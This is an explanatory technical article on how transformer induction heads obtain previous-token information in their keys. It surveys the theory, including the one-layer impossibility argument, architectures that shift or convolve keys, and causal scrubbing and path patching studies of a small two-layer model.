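# Where induction heads get their previous-token information when no single previous-token head supplies it

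## How an induction head works and why its keys need the previous token

An induction head is a component of a transformer language model that continues repeated sequences. If a text contains the token A followed by B, and A turns up again later, the head attends to that B and makes B a more likely next prediction. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found such heads in small transformers and worked out from the weights how they operate. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed them through the training of 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared within a narrow window early in training. In the same window, the models became much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier text to predict later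 text. Induction heads have been a standard example in interpretability research ever since. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), includes three case studies of them.

In the usual explanation, one head in an earlier layer copies information about each token one position forward, and the induction head then uses it. A short proof shows why this information must move before the induction head can act. Studies of particular small models found that a single dedicated head moves it, but this may not hold in other models.

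Olsson and colleagues define induction heads purely by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the score of the token it attends to (copying). Because the tokens are random, ordinary statistics of language don't help predict the next one. A head that passes both tests counts as an induction head, however it finds the right position.

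### Tokens, heads and the residual stream

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector called its embedding. The model keeps one vector per token position, called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, so the residual stream at a position is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers at that position.

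MLP layers, the feed-forward part of the model, transform each position separately and move nothing between positions. Attention heads do the moving. At every position a head multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j is the score of j, and in ordinary left-to-right models j can be i itself or any earlier position. A softmax then turns scores into attention weights: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1. The head averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O, and adds it to the residual stream at i. (Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, also divide each score by the square root of the key's dimension, a constant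 that the formulas below absorb into the weights.)

Elhage and colleagues observed that these matrices only ever act in pairs. The product W_QK = W_Q^T W_K, which they call the QK circuit, determines where a head attends. The product W_OV = W_O W_V, the OV circuit, determines what the head copies from there. An induction head depends on this separation because it has to use A to find where to attend and then copy B.

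### The two-layer circuit on A B C A

Take the text A B C A. The model should predict B next, and the textbook circuit gets there in three steps.

1. A head in an earlier layer, the previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before and copies information about the token it finds there. The residual stream at B now contains B's own embedding plus a vector that encodes A as the preceding token. At C it contains a vector that encodes B.
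2. The induction head, in a later layer, computes a query from the last A. It computes its keys from the vectors that the earlier head wrote, so the key at B encodes A. The query matches that key, and the head attends to B.
3. The head's OV circuit copies B, which raises B's score as the next token.

The query from the last A matches the token after the first A, rather than the first A itself, because the two positions store A in different forms. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) gives explicit weights for such a circuit. The OV matrix of its previous-token head maps the embedding of A to a vector nearly orthogonal to all the ordinary embeddings. "A is here" and "A came just before" are therefore separate directions in the residual stream, and one position can hold both without confusion. The induction head's QK matrix matches the ordinary embedding of A in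 the query with the altered version in the key, so the first A, which carries only the ordinary version, scores near zero. The weights don't need careful tuning because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal. In a simplified model, Bietti and colleagues froze the matrices that do the altering at random values.

The previous-token head attends by position. In the same construction, its query-key matrix pairs each position's vector with the previous position's vector, regardless of which tokens are there.

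In symbols, let x_i be the embedding of the token at position i, where the query comes from, and let x_(j-1) be the embedding of the token just before a candidate position j. The previous-token head adds W_OV x_(j-1) to the residual stream at j. The induction head's score for j then contains the term

x_i^T W_QK (W_OV x_(j-1))

where W_OV belongs to the previous-token head and W_QK to the induction head. The term is large when the token at i is the same as the token at j-1, provided that the product of the two matrices matches each token with itself. Elhage and colleagues checked this in the weights of a trained two-layer model. A matrix that matches tokens with themselves should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and so should one that copies tokens. All the induction heads in the model came out strongly positive on both counts.

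K-composition is the name for what happens inside the brackets: the output of an earlier component changes a later head's keys, and so where that head attends. Q-composition is the counterpart on the query side, where an earlier component's output changes a later head's queries. Both can occur in one score. After the first layer, the residual stream at i and at j is a sum of the token's own embedding and whatever the previous-token head added, so multiplying out gives four terms:

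| Term | What it compares |
| --- | --- |
| x_i^T W_QK x_j | the current token with the candidate token |
| x_i^T W_QK (W_OV x_(j-1)) | the current token with the token before the candidate (K-composition) |
| (W_OV x_(i-1))^T W_QK x_j | the token before the current one with the candidate (Q-composition) |
| (W_OV x_(i-1))^T W_QK (W_OV x_(j-1)) | the two preceding tokens with each other (both) |

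The basic induction circuit uses only the K-composition term. In the sequence A B C A, the direct term compares the final A with B, which doesn't help determine whether B followed an earlier A. Olsson and colleagues note that the attended token's identity is nearly irrelevant to deciding where to attend, although it is what the head then copies.

Suppose a match scores 5 and the other three positions score 0. (The first A has nothing before it, so we assume the earlier head writes nothing there.) Then B receives e^5/(e^5+3) ≈ 148.4/151.4, or about 98%, of the attention, and each of the other positions gets less than 1%.

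The same score gives B a much smaller share of the attention in a long text. With one match among 1,000 positions, a score of 5 gives B only about 13%, and returning to 98% takes a score of about 10.8. So the strength of the previous-token signal matters as well as its presence. Attention that goes to other positions may still be useful. According to *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), the circuit counts exact matches only in the limit of very large scores. At finite scale it behaves like the smoothing methods of older n-gram models, which predicted words from counts of short sequences and had to reserve some probability for sequences absent from their training data.

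### Why a first-layer head cannot do this alone

Could the induction head manage without anything before it? Compare two texts of equal length, with the same filler in place of the dots and no further A in it:

A B C … A

D B C … A

In the upper text, a head at the final A should attend to B. In the lower text it should not, because B follows D there. In the first layer, the residual stream at each position contains only that token's embedding and perhaps its position. The final A therefore gives the same query in both texts. B also gives the same key, since it is the same token in the same place, at the same distance from the final A. So a first-layer head must give B the same score in both texts, whatever its weights.

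There is a small gap in this. Equal scores do not guarantee equal attention, because the softmax divides by a total that also includes the first token. A head could in principle give D such a high score that it drains attention away from B in the lower text. (This is not far-fetched: Elhage and colleagues saw induction heads fall back on the first token of a text when there was no match.) Another pair of texts closes the gap:

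A B D C … A

D B A C … A

Here B and C keep their positions, so a first-layer head gives each of them the same score in both texts. Softmax may scale their attention up or down, but it scales both by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Induction requires the head to favour B over C in the upper text and C over B in the lower one, which no first-layer head can do.

This limit applies to each head separately, but a layer has many heads, and their combined output might get around it. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that for a one-layer transformer to solve the task on texts of n tokens, the number of heads times the embedding dimension times the bits of numerical precision must grow at least in proportion to n. With two layers, a constant number of heads and a constant embedding dimension are enough, and precision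 need only grow with the logarithm of n, as long as the vocabulary is no larger than n.

The proof uses the transformer to send a message between two people. Alice holds a string of k bits, and Bob holds a number that picks out one of them. Alice may send Bob a single message, after which Bob has to name the bit. By a standard result, the message needs at least k bits, since Alice does not know which bit Bob will want. The transformer's input interleaves Alice's bits with Bob's markers, with a question mark just before the bit he wants, a zero before each of the others, and a final question mark at the end of the sequence. A transformer that solves the induction task outputs Bob's bit at that last position. In a one-layer model, each attention score depends only on the two tokens involved and their positions, so the sums in the attention formula split into a part that Alice can compute and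 a part that Bob can compute. Alice sends her partial sums for every head, and Bob finishes the calculation. Her message takes a number of bits proportional to heads times dimension times precision, so that product must grow at least in proportion to k.

The theorem does not by itself explain why real one-layer models fail. The small models of Olsson and colleagues had 12 heads per layer, 768 dimensions and a context of 8,192 tokens. Heads times dimension is 9,216, which exceeds the context length even before multiplying by the bits of precision, so a bound that holds only up to an unspecified constant cannot rule out one-layer models of this size. The evidence that they fail comes from experiments. Olsson and colleagues never saw induction heads form in their ordinary one-layer models. Bietti and colleagues trained models on strings of characters with statistics taken from Shakespeare, but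 chose certain trigger characters and gave each one a random successor that stayed the same throughout a string. Once a trigger had appeared, a two-layer model predicted its successor with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every string, and 95% when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%. Single-layer models also failed the copying task in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026). A two-layer model solved it at around training step 200, at the same time as heads in its first layer specialised in the previous token and heads in its second layer became induction heads.

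### Keys or queries

The proof shows that information has to cross between positions before the induction head acts, but not that it has to end up in the keys. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model that adds a position vector to each token's embedding. An earlier head at the last A attends back to the first A and copies its position vector. The induction head then uses this vector in its query, which is called Q-composition. Its query matrix shifts the position forward by one, so the head attends to the token after the first A. The keys need only their own positions. Olsson and colleagues call this pointer arithmetic because the model in effect computes an address.

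Pointer arithmetic requires position vectors in the residual stream. The Anthropic models did not have them, and neither do models with rotary position encoding, which uses position only when a head compares queries with keys. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, the shift happened mainly through K-composition, though more elaborate induction heads also relied partly on the query side.

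Masked diffusion language models fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, so the position being predicted holds only a mask symbol, which is useless as a query. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) finds that in such a model, a first-layer head that attends to a neighbouring token supplies most of the information induction heads match, both in the query at the mask and in the key at the answer. In an ordinary left-to-right model, the current token is visible and its own embedding can serve as the query, so only the keys in the basic circuit need information from another position.

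### The signal and its supplier

If an induction head relies on its keys, the relevant score is x_i^T W_QK s_j, where the previous-token signal s_j is the part of the residual stream at position j that depends on the token at j-1. With a dedicated previous-token head, s_j is W_OV x_(j-1). But the 98% in the worked example would be the same for any other signal that gives a score of 5 where the preceding token is A and 0 elsewhere. The circuit requires a previous-token signal in the keys, but that signal need not come from one dedicated head.

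Elhage and colleagues describe K-composition with a previous-token head as the minimal way to build an induction head, and say that other two-layer models develop a head that attends somewhat further back. In their main example, the previous-token head also gives some attention to the current token and to the token two back. They later found a bug in the code behind their diagram of how the heads connect. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also rely on another head, which attends to the last several tokens.

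Idealised previous-token heads are difficult to build with softmax because it never gives a position a weight of exactly zero. Yang and colleagues list their method for retrieving the preceding position only for "hard" attention, a theoretical variant in which the highest-scoring positions receive all the weight.

Deleting heads from larger models supports the idea that induction needs a previous-token signal, but leaves the source of that signal uncertain. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports deleting every head strongly selective for the previous token from three open language models, eight or nine heads per model, and then testing induction on synthetic sequences. In Pythia 1B, accuracy fell from 4.05% to zero, while deleting a matched random set of heads left it at 4.40%. In OLMo 1B, it fell from 1.00% to zero, against 2.20% with random deletions. In OLMoE, it fell from 4.80% to 0.30%,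 but random deletions also lowered it to 1.30%, so this result is weaker evidence. Accuracy was very low in all three models before any heads were deleted, and deleting the heads as a group cannot show whether one is indispensable or several supply the signal together.

Several attention heads could each supply part of the previous-token information, or heads could select the preceding word by its content. The information could also come from MLP layers that transform what attention has already moved, from rotary position encoding, or from an architecture that mixes each key directly with its neighbour's. More than one of these sources may contribute.

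## Architectures that give keys the previous token directly

If induction needs only a previous-token signal in the keys, a model whose architecture supplies that signal should be able to perform induction without any earlier head. Several research groups have built such models by mixing each position's key with the previous position's, either inside the attention layer or just before it.

### Smeared keys

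Olsson and colleagues built the simplest version. Each head has one extra trainable number α, which a sigmoid function σ squeezes into the range from 0 to 1. The head uses it to blend every key with the one before:

k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j-1)

Queries and values still come from a single position. The change to the keys alone means the argument from pairs of texts no longer applies, because the key at B now depends on whether A or D came before it.

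In-context learning is measured here as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In ordinary multi-layer models, this difference jumps from under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. With smeared keys, one-layer models, which otherwise never gain much in-context learning, also developed it, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier. So the second layer seems to matter mainly because it lets a key depend on two tokens. The earlier start in deeper models also suggests that ordinary models spend some of their early training learning to supply previous-token information.

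Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones. Smeared keys show a minimal mechanism for in-context learning, and large models may well have others.

### What a blended key costs

In the A B C A example, with a score of 5 for a full match and the blend set to one half, the key at B is half B and half A, so the query from the last A gives it a score of 2.5. The first and last A each keep half of their own key, so they also score 2.5. (We assume that nothing is blended into the first key.) B gets 32% of the attention, and the two copies of A together get 65%. Larger weights don't help, since B still gets only a third with a match score of 10.

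The head can break this tie by learning a smaller share for the current token:

| Share of the current token's key | Score at B | Score at each A | Attention on B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (ordinary head) | 0 | 5 | 0.3% |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 32% |
| 1/4 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 84% |
| 1/10 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 98% |

The two-layer circuit avoids this trade-off because its previous-token head writes the preceding token in a different form from the current token, whereas a smeared key uses the same form for both. A head that only does basic induction loses little by dropping the current token from its keys, but it can no longer select a position by that token.

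A toy replication shows that a model with smeared keys can perform well without induction. It used attention-only models with four heads per layer and 5,000 to 10,000 parameters, trained on sequences of 24 letters in which a random block of six appears four times. A one-layer model with smeared keys reached a loss of 1.24, slightly better than the 1.40 of an ordinary two-layer model. Because the block length never changes, the next letter is always the one five positions back, and a head can find it by attending a fixed distance back. The weights and attention patterns suggest that two of the smeared model's heads did this, while the other two suppressed recent letters. The two-layer model apparently used K-composition.

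The difference showed up on sequences with two different blocks, such as XYZRSTABCDEF. If the text went on to repeat the second block, the smeared model's loss was 0.73 and the two-layer model's was 6.42. If it repeated the first block, the smeared model's loss was 0.99 and the two-layer model's was 0.73.

### Shifting keys and values separately

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, extended the blend to values and let the weights take any size or sign:

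k_j ← α₁ k_j + α₂ k_(j-1)

v_j ← β₁ v_j + β₂ v_(j-1)

Each head learns its own four numbers, although heads that share keys and values also share these numbers. Induction corresponds to α₁ = 0, α₂ = 1, β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0, so the key comes from the preceding token and the value from the current one. Xu and colleagues prove that a single layer with one such head can compute an idealised induction head exactly. The two-layer construction they compare it with needs vectors twice as wide, because each position has to store the preceding token as well as its own. The softmax in that construction's first layer also makes it only approximate.

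Xu and colleagues' toy test used random sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens and models with about 20 million parameters outside the embeddings. Models with one ordinary layer struggled, while those with two learned the task perfectly. One layer with shifting also learned it perfectly, much faster than two ordinary layers and with half the parameters. Four ordinary layers learned no faster than two. As a control, they trained models to memorise about 200 fixed three-token sequences, where the answer doesn't depend on finding an earlier copy. Shifting made no difference there, so it doesn't make every task easier.

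They also looked at what a language model with 2.9 billion parameters did with these numbers. It has 128 sets of them:

| | Current key has more weight | Previous key has more weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current value has more weight | 50 | 17 |
| Previous value has more weight | 9 | 52 |

Only the 17 sets at the top right have the pattern for induction. The random starting values would put about 32 in each cell, so training made this pattern less common. The 52 sets at the bottom right pair the previous key with the previous value, which makes them similar to ordinary heads shifted by one position. One set in the 17th layer has weights of 0.08 and 0.43 for the current and previous keys, and 0.34 and −0.15 for the current and previous values. Its heads attend to a token based mostly on the token before it, and subtract some of that earlier token's value from what they copy.

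These counts don't identify the model's induction heads. In a later layer, an unshifted key may already contain the previous token because an earlier layer put it there, and a head with the right weights may not perform induction.

### Convolutions and separate channels

Smearing and KV shifting apply the same weights to a whole key. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, gives each coordinate of the vector its own weights, and mixes in the three preceding positions:

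h_t ← h_t + w₀⊙h_t + w₁⊙h_(t-1) + w₂⊙h_(t-2) + w₃⊙h_(t-3)

Here ⊙ denotes elementwise multiplication. The operation is a short convolution, which Allen-Zhu calls a Canon layer, after the musical form in which voices repeat a melody at a delay. A Canon layer can go in four places in a transformer block: before attention; on the queries, keys and values; before the MLP; and inside the MLP.

Separate weights remove the tie between A and B. Half of a key's coordinates can hold the current token and the other half the preceding one, so the query can match on the preceding token alone. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) uses this arrangement in a theoretical circuit for Mamba, a recurrent model that compresses the text so far into a fixed-size state. The circuit duplicates each embedding and shifts one copy by one position, so every position holds a pair of neighbouring tokens. The final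 step picks out the half that holds the answer.

Allen-Zhu reports that a one-layer transformer needed vectors of at least 128 dimensions in a copying test with 500 tokens. Sixteen dimensions were enough for a two-layer transformer, or for a one-layer transformer with Canon. This fits Sanford and colleagues' theorem that a single layer can make up for missing depth with width.

### Gains in larger models

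These designs also improve full language models:

| Design | Model | Training tokens | Measure | Without | With |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KV shifting (Xu and colleagues) | 2.9B | 500B | average of 8 benchmarks | 36.45 | 38.57 |
| KV shifting (Xu and colleagues) | 19B | 200B | average of 8 benchmarks | 38.06 | 38.83 |
| Canon (Allen-Zhu) | 1.3B | 1T | MMLU | 44.5 | 47.0 |
| Canon (Allen-Zhu) | 8B | 1T | MMLU | 60.6 | 62.4 |
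| Fixed convolution (Sieberling and colleagues) | 1.8B | 100B | perplexity (lower is better) | 11.71 | 11.50 |
| Dynamic convolution (Sieberling and colleagues) | 1.9B | 100B | perplexity (lower is better) | 11.71 | 11.24 |

The Canon figures come from a later part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026). The 8B model with Canon reached the ordinary model's final score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, with about 30% fewer training tokens. The Canon models also apply rotary position encoding to only a quarter of each head's dimensions, so the gain comes from both changes together. The last two rows come from *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues, 2026). In a dynamic convolution, the weights depend on the current token's vector instead of staying fixed.

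The more detailed experiments suggest that most of these gains come from something other than easier induction. Sieberling and colleagues applied dynamic convolutions to different parts of attention in a model with about 300 million parameters. Perplexity fell from 19.12 to 18.83 when they convolved only the keys, to 18.69 with only the queries, and to 18.56 with only the values. Convolving all three lowered it to 18.10. Basic induction needs the previous token in the keys, but convolving only the keys gave the smallest improvement.

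They also varied how many positions the convolution covers. At width 1 it only rescales the current token's vector, yet perplexity fell to 18.42, which accounts for about two thirds of the whole improvement. Adding the previous token lowered perplexity to 18.17, and adding the one before that lowered it to 18.08.

Allen-Zhu gives another reason for doubt. In one of the synthetic tasks, the model sees a list of links between items and must name the item k steps along the chain, so k = 1 is ordinary recall. In some settings, models learned k = 1 at nearly the same rate with and without Canon, while Canon helped a great deal for k from 2 to 16. A Canon layer in the first block alone recovered only a small fraction of the gain, although basic induction needs only one early shift. Allen-Zhu attributes this to links between neighbouring positions in every layer, which help training build multi-step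 solutions out of simpler ones. In any case, a transformer with eight or more layers seems to learn the previous-token signal easily without Canon.

According to Allen-Zhu, two open models, Inkling (975 billion parameters) and Marin (535 billion), now apply short convolutions to their keys. An induction head in such a model could work without any previous-token head.

### Tracing the signal through a convolution

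Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, tested in small models whether a convolution had taken over the job of an earlier head, which benchmark scores can't show. Each text contained 32 pairs of a key token and a value token, followed by one of the keys, and the model had to produce its value. (These "keys" and "values" are tokens in the text, not the vectors inside an attention head.) They replaced the relevant key token with a different one, which ruined the prediction. Then they restored the original internal vector at a single position before the second layer. If restoring it at the value token brings back the correct answer, information about the key token must already have moved there.

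In an ordinary two-layer transformer with 64-dimensional vectors, the probability of the right answer fell from 99.9% to 5.5%, and restoring the vector at the value token brought it back to 99.9%. The same happened in Based, an architecture that alternates short convolutions with a form of attention that needs less computation. With 256-dimensional vectors, the probability fell from 98.5% to 7.4% and returned to 98.5%. So in Based, a convolution supplies the information that a previous-token head would supply in a transformer.

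Mamba also relies on its convolution for this task. It failed when the convolution covered only the current token and succeeded when it covered the previous one as well. Arora and colleagues examined the layer and found that, in nine of the ten models that had learned the task to a useful degree, the convolution moved the information past the value token to the next key token, so a search limited to the value token would have missed it.

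The models without a convolution may have failed partly because of how they were trained. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) cites Okpekpe and Orvieto, who recovered much of Mamba's recall without the convolution by tuning the learning rate. But Arora and colleagues had also tried a wide range of learning rates, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

The next experiment used a harder task, in which a grammar generates the text and related tokens need not be neighbours. Mamba learned this task even without its convolution, reaching 93.4% with 256 dimensions. This time, restoring the vector at the value token repaired most of the answer, because the model had switched to a two-layer mechanism like the transformer's. The same architecture can therefore get its signal from different components, depending on the task and which other components are available.

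A one-layer model with smeared keys shows that having previous-token information in the keys is enough for induction. But neither this model nor the other designs that supply the information directly can show whether an ordinary transformer gets it from one head or several. To find out, researchers have to remove or alter components of the ordinary transformer.

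## Testing whether one previous-token head explains the keys

In 2022 the AI safety group Redwood Research tested whether a clear previous-token head in a small ordinary transformer supplied everything the induction heads' keys needed. Redwood's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes the method. Researchers state which inputs to a component they think matter, replace every other input with the same input computed on a different text, and measure how much worse the model predicts. If they were right, the predictions should hardly change.

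### How causal scrubbing works

A hypothesis is a simplified diagram of the model's computation. Each part of the diagram corresponds to a part of the model, such as an attention head, and is labeled with the feature that part represents. The algorithm starts at the model's output and works backwards. It replaces each input the diagram includes with that input's value on another text with the same feature. For example, if a head's output represents only "the previous token was A", its output on any other text with A in that place should work equally well. The algorithm replaces each input the diagram omits with its value on a random text. It makes all these replacements at once, so the whole hypothesis gets a single score.

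Researchers often test a component by setting its output to zero or to its average. Redwood Research argues that both can mislead. Later layers may receive vectors that the model never produces in normal use, and predictions may get worse for that reason alone. An output taken from another text is one the model does produce, but it is unrelated to the current text.

An induction head computes its query, key and value from the same residual stream, so testing the keys separately requires an extra step. The researchers rewrote the model to give the query, key and value their own copies of the stream, and split each copy into contributions from the embedding and from each first-layer head. The rewritten model gives exactly the same output as the original as long as every copy comes from the same text.

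### The model and the baseline

The model had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLP layers. Redwood Research numbered the heads by layer and by index within the layer, starting from zero. On short texts, head 0.0 mostly attended to the previous token, while heads 1.5 and 1.6 behaved like induction heads. The model added position vectors to queries and keys but never to values, so no position information entered the residual stream. The model therefore could not use the pointer arithmetic found in GPT-2.

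The texts came from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. The researchers scored only predictions that followed tokens for which repeating an earlier continuation tends to predict better than two-token statistics. They selected these tokens by their average behaviour, so the test also included cases where induction gives the wrong answer. A good hypothesis therefore had to capture both when and how the heads act.

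The model's loss on these predictions was 0.160. When the researchers replaced the outputs of both induction heads with their outputs on other texts, the loss rose to 0.213. The difference of 0.053 is what a hypothesis has to explain. If a partly scrubbed model has loss L, its score is

(0.213 − L) / 0.053

A score of 100% means the loss is back to its original value, and 0% means the hypothesis does no better than scrubbing the induction heads completely. Scores can fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so they aren't true fractions.

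### The textbook circuit

The first hypothesis was the textbook circuit. Queries and values depend only on the embedding of the token at their own position, and keys depend only on what head 0.0 copies from the position before. To test the keys, the researchers built the vector at each position j from two texts. If x marks embeddings from the real text, a prime marks anything from the other text, and a′_(j,k) is the weight that head 0.0 gives from position j to position k in the other text, then the key is computed from

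x′_j + h′_j + a′_(j,j-1) W_OV x_(j-1) + Σ_(k≠j-1) a′_(j,k) W_OV x′_k

Here h′_j is the combined output of the other seven first-layer heads, and W_OV belongs to head 0.0. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before it enters a head. Only the preceding token, x_(j-1), comes from the real text, and even the attention weights of head 0.0 come from elsewhere.

The table gives the scores for this hypothesis and its later refinements. The first three columns of figures come from scrubbing the keys, queries or values alone, and the last comes from scrubbing all three together.

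| Hypothesis | Keys | Queries | Values | All together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Textbook circuit | 79% | 51% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. All first-layer heads, with average attention | 86% | 76% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Last three tokens for keys and queries | 91% | 87% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Previous-token and same-token heads left unscrubbed | 97% | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Same-token heads treated as attending to the current token | 91% | 97% | 97% | 86% |

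The textbook circuit's combined score is only 35% mainly because of the queries rather than the keys. In every row, the combined score is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. For the textbook circuit, that product is 0.79 × 0.51 × 0.90 = 0.36, where 0.51 is the query score. With perfect queries, the product would be about 0.71.

### What 79% means for the keys

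With queries and values intact, the loss still fell from 0.213 to about 0.171 when the keys received information about the preceding token only through head 0.0. This head can evidently supply most of the information these keys need. Since the test used attention weights from another text, the head must also attend to the previous position in much the same way regardless of the words.

This doesn't mean that head 0.0 supplies 79% of the previous-token signal, because attention doesn't rise in proportion to the signal. In the A B C A example, a score of 5 gives B about 98% of the attention, and a head that supplied only half of that score would still give B 80%. In a text of 1,000 positions, it takes a score of about 10.8 to give B 98%, and half of that score would give B only 18%. The same share of the signal can therefore preserve most of the attention or very little of it, depending on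 the length of the text. The loss also depends nonlinearly on the attention.

A second head may also write the preceding token into the keys as strongly as head 0.0 does. Keeping head 0.0 alone might then restore nearly all the performance, and the second head would seem to contribute nothing. Researchers would have to scrub only head 0.0 out of the keys to find such a head. Redwood Research did not report that experiment, and the group deletions in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* are not a substitute for it.

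We also cannot attribute the missing 21 points to other sources of previous-token information, because keys may contain other useful information and head 0.0 may depart from its usual attention pattern in ways that matter. The refinements help separate these possibilities.

### What the refinements added

The first refinement let all eight first-layer heads contribute, still with attention weights from the other text, so each head kept its usual tendency to attend to a given position but could not adjust to the text being processed. The heads could pass on the preceding token for the keys and the current token for the queries and values. The score for the keys rose from 79% to 86%, and the combined score from 35% to 62%. The seven-point gain for the keys is the study's most direct evidence that heads other than 0.0 also supply some previous-token information.

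The second refinement let keys and queries use the current token and the two before it. An induction head might respond more strongly to a longer match, such as X A B … X A, than to a match on A alone. It might also act only on certain B tokens, which would require the key to contain B. With this refinement, the keys reached 91% and the combined score reached 76%. The researchers tried other sets of positions and found that using these three tokens for both keys and queries was the smallest set that captured nearly all of the benefit.

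For the third refinement, they looked at the other first-layer heads. Heads 0.2 and 0.5, and to some extent 0.1, often attend to every copy of the current token. At the word "Democratic", for example, head 0.2 attended to all the occurrences of "Democratic" so far. First-layer heads read only token embeddings, so copying from an earlier "Democratic" gives the same result as copying from the current one. Borrowed attention weights don't preserve this pattern, because the copies are in different places in different texts. A head that gives nearly all its attention to copies of the current token might give them only 30% with borrowed weights.

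The researchers therefore ran these three heads and head 0.0 on the real text, with nothing replaced. The keys rose to 97% and the combined score to 91%. But this hypothesis allows the four heads to do anything at all, so its higher score comes with a vaguer explanation. (In the extreme, a hypothesis that every connection matters would score 100% and explain nothing.)

The fourth, more specific refinement replaced the three same-token heads with versions that always attend to the current position, and took the difference between these versions and the real heads from the other text. It did this only for the queries and returned to the second refinement for the keys. The combined score was 86%, so this simple description of the same-token heads lost little.

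The keys fell back to 91%, mainly because head 0.0 was again using borrowed attention weights. This head doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", where the apostrophe takes up two tokens, it attends from "ve" to "I". After "a" or "an", it can also attend two tokens back, and at a full stop it attends more than usual to the current token. In an extra experiment, the researchers used a few rules like these to sort positions into typical and atypical, and borrowed attention weights only from positions of the same type. That raised the keys to 94% and the combined score to 89%.

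Letting other heads pass on the previous token recovered about 7 of the 21 points missing on the key side. Including the current token and the token two back recovered another 5, and most of the next 6 came from using head 0.0's real attention pattern. Adding the refinements in a different order might divide the points differently. Still, a large part of what the textbook circuit missed in the keys came from something other than a second head supplying the previous token.

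### Why the queries did worse

The textbook circuit computes the query directly from the embedding of the current token. In this model, the same-token heads also write a transformed copy of that token into the residual stream at the same position, and the induction heads seem to read both the embedding and the copy. Replacing the first-layer heads' contribution to the query swapped the transformed copy for a copy of some other token. The query then mixed the right token with a wrong one, which explains why its score was only 51%.

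Letting the first-layer heads pass on the current token raised the query score to 76%. Allowing the last three tokens raised it to 87%, and treating the same-token heads correctly raised it to 97%. With the changes made in this order, 35 of the 46 points came from a better account of how the model represents the current token, and 11 from earlier tokens. The low query score is therefore mostly evidence that the current token reaches the query by more than one path, and tells us little about where the keys get the previous token.

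The 11 points matter for the K-composition account. To match X A in the query with X A before the candidate, a head has to combine information from earlier heads in both the query and the key, which is the fourth term in the expansion of the attention score. The key must then encode the previous two tokens, and a first-layer head that attends only to the previous position can't supply the earlier of the two.

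### Path patching on the same model

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) tested this model again with a simpler version of the method. A path is one route from an input token to the output, for example from the token at j-1 through head 0.0 into the key of an induction head. Path patching keeps the real text on every path that is important under the hypothesis and uses a single different text on all the others.

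Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also changed the measure. The 2022 study compared average losses, so a lower loss on one token could cancel out a higher loss on another. They give the example of an article that mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. At the second "Newport", the original model wrongly predicts "Folk" by induction. A patched model that is worse at induction therefore gets a lower loss on "Jazz", and in an average this counts in favour of the hypothesis, even though the patched model has failed to reproduce the original's behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the absolute change in loss on each token, so that every departure from the original counts against the hypothesis. They also included all tokens rather than only the selected ones. The two sets of percentages are therefore not comparable.

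On the new measure, the textbook circuit explained 53.3% for the keys, 48.7% for the queries and 64.1% for the values, and 28.2% for all three together. The combined figure rose as they added paths:

| Paths counted as important | Explained |
| --- | --- |
| Textbook circuit | 28.2% |
| The same tokens through all first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Last three tokens for keys and queries | 55.2% |
| Current token in the keys of head 1.5 | 73.5% |

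Letting all eight heads carry the preceding token to the keys, but nothing from further back, raised the score only from about 53% to 55.8%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues took this as a sign that tokens before j-1 are useful to the keys. They identified head 0.6, which attends to several recent tokens at once, as a likely source of that information. Elhage and colleagues' corrected diagram of a different two-layer model also includes such a head.

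The last row adds a finding that the 2022 study missed. Head 1.5 performs induction, but it also seems to follow a cruder rule that a word that has already appeared is likely to appear again, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call parroting. To follow this rule, the head must attend to words that often repeat, such as names, regardless of what came before them. Its keys therefore need the current token, B, and the preceding token doesn't help.

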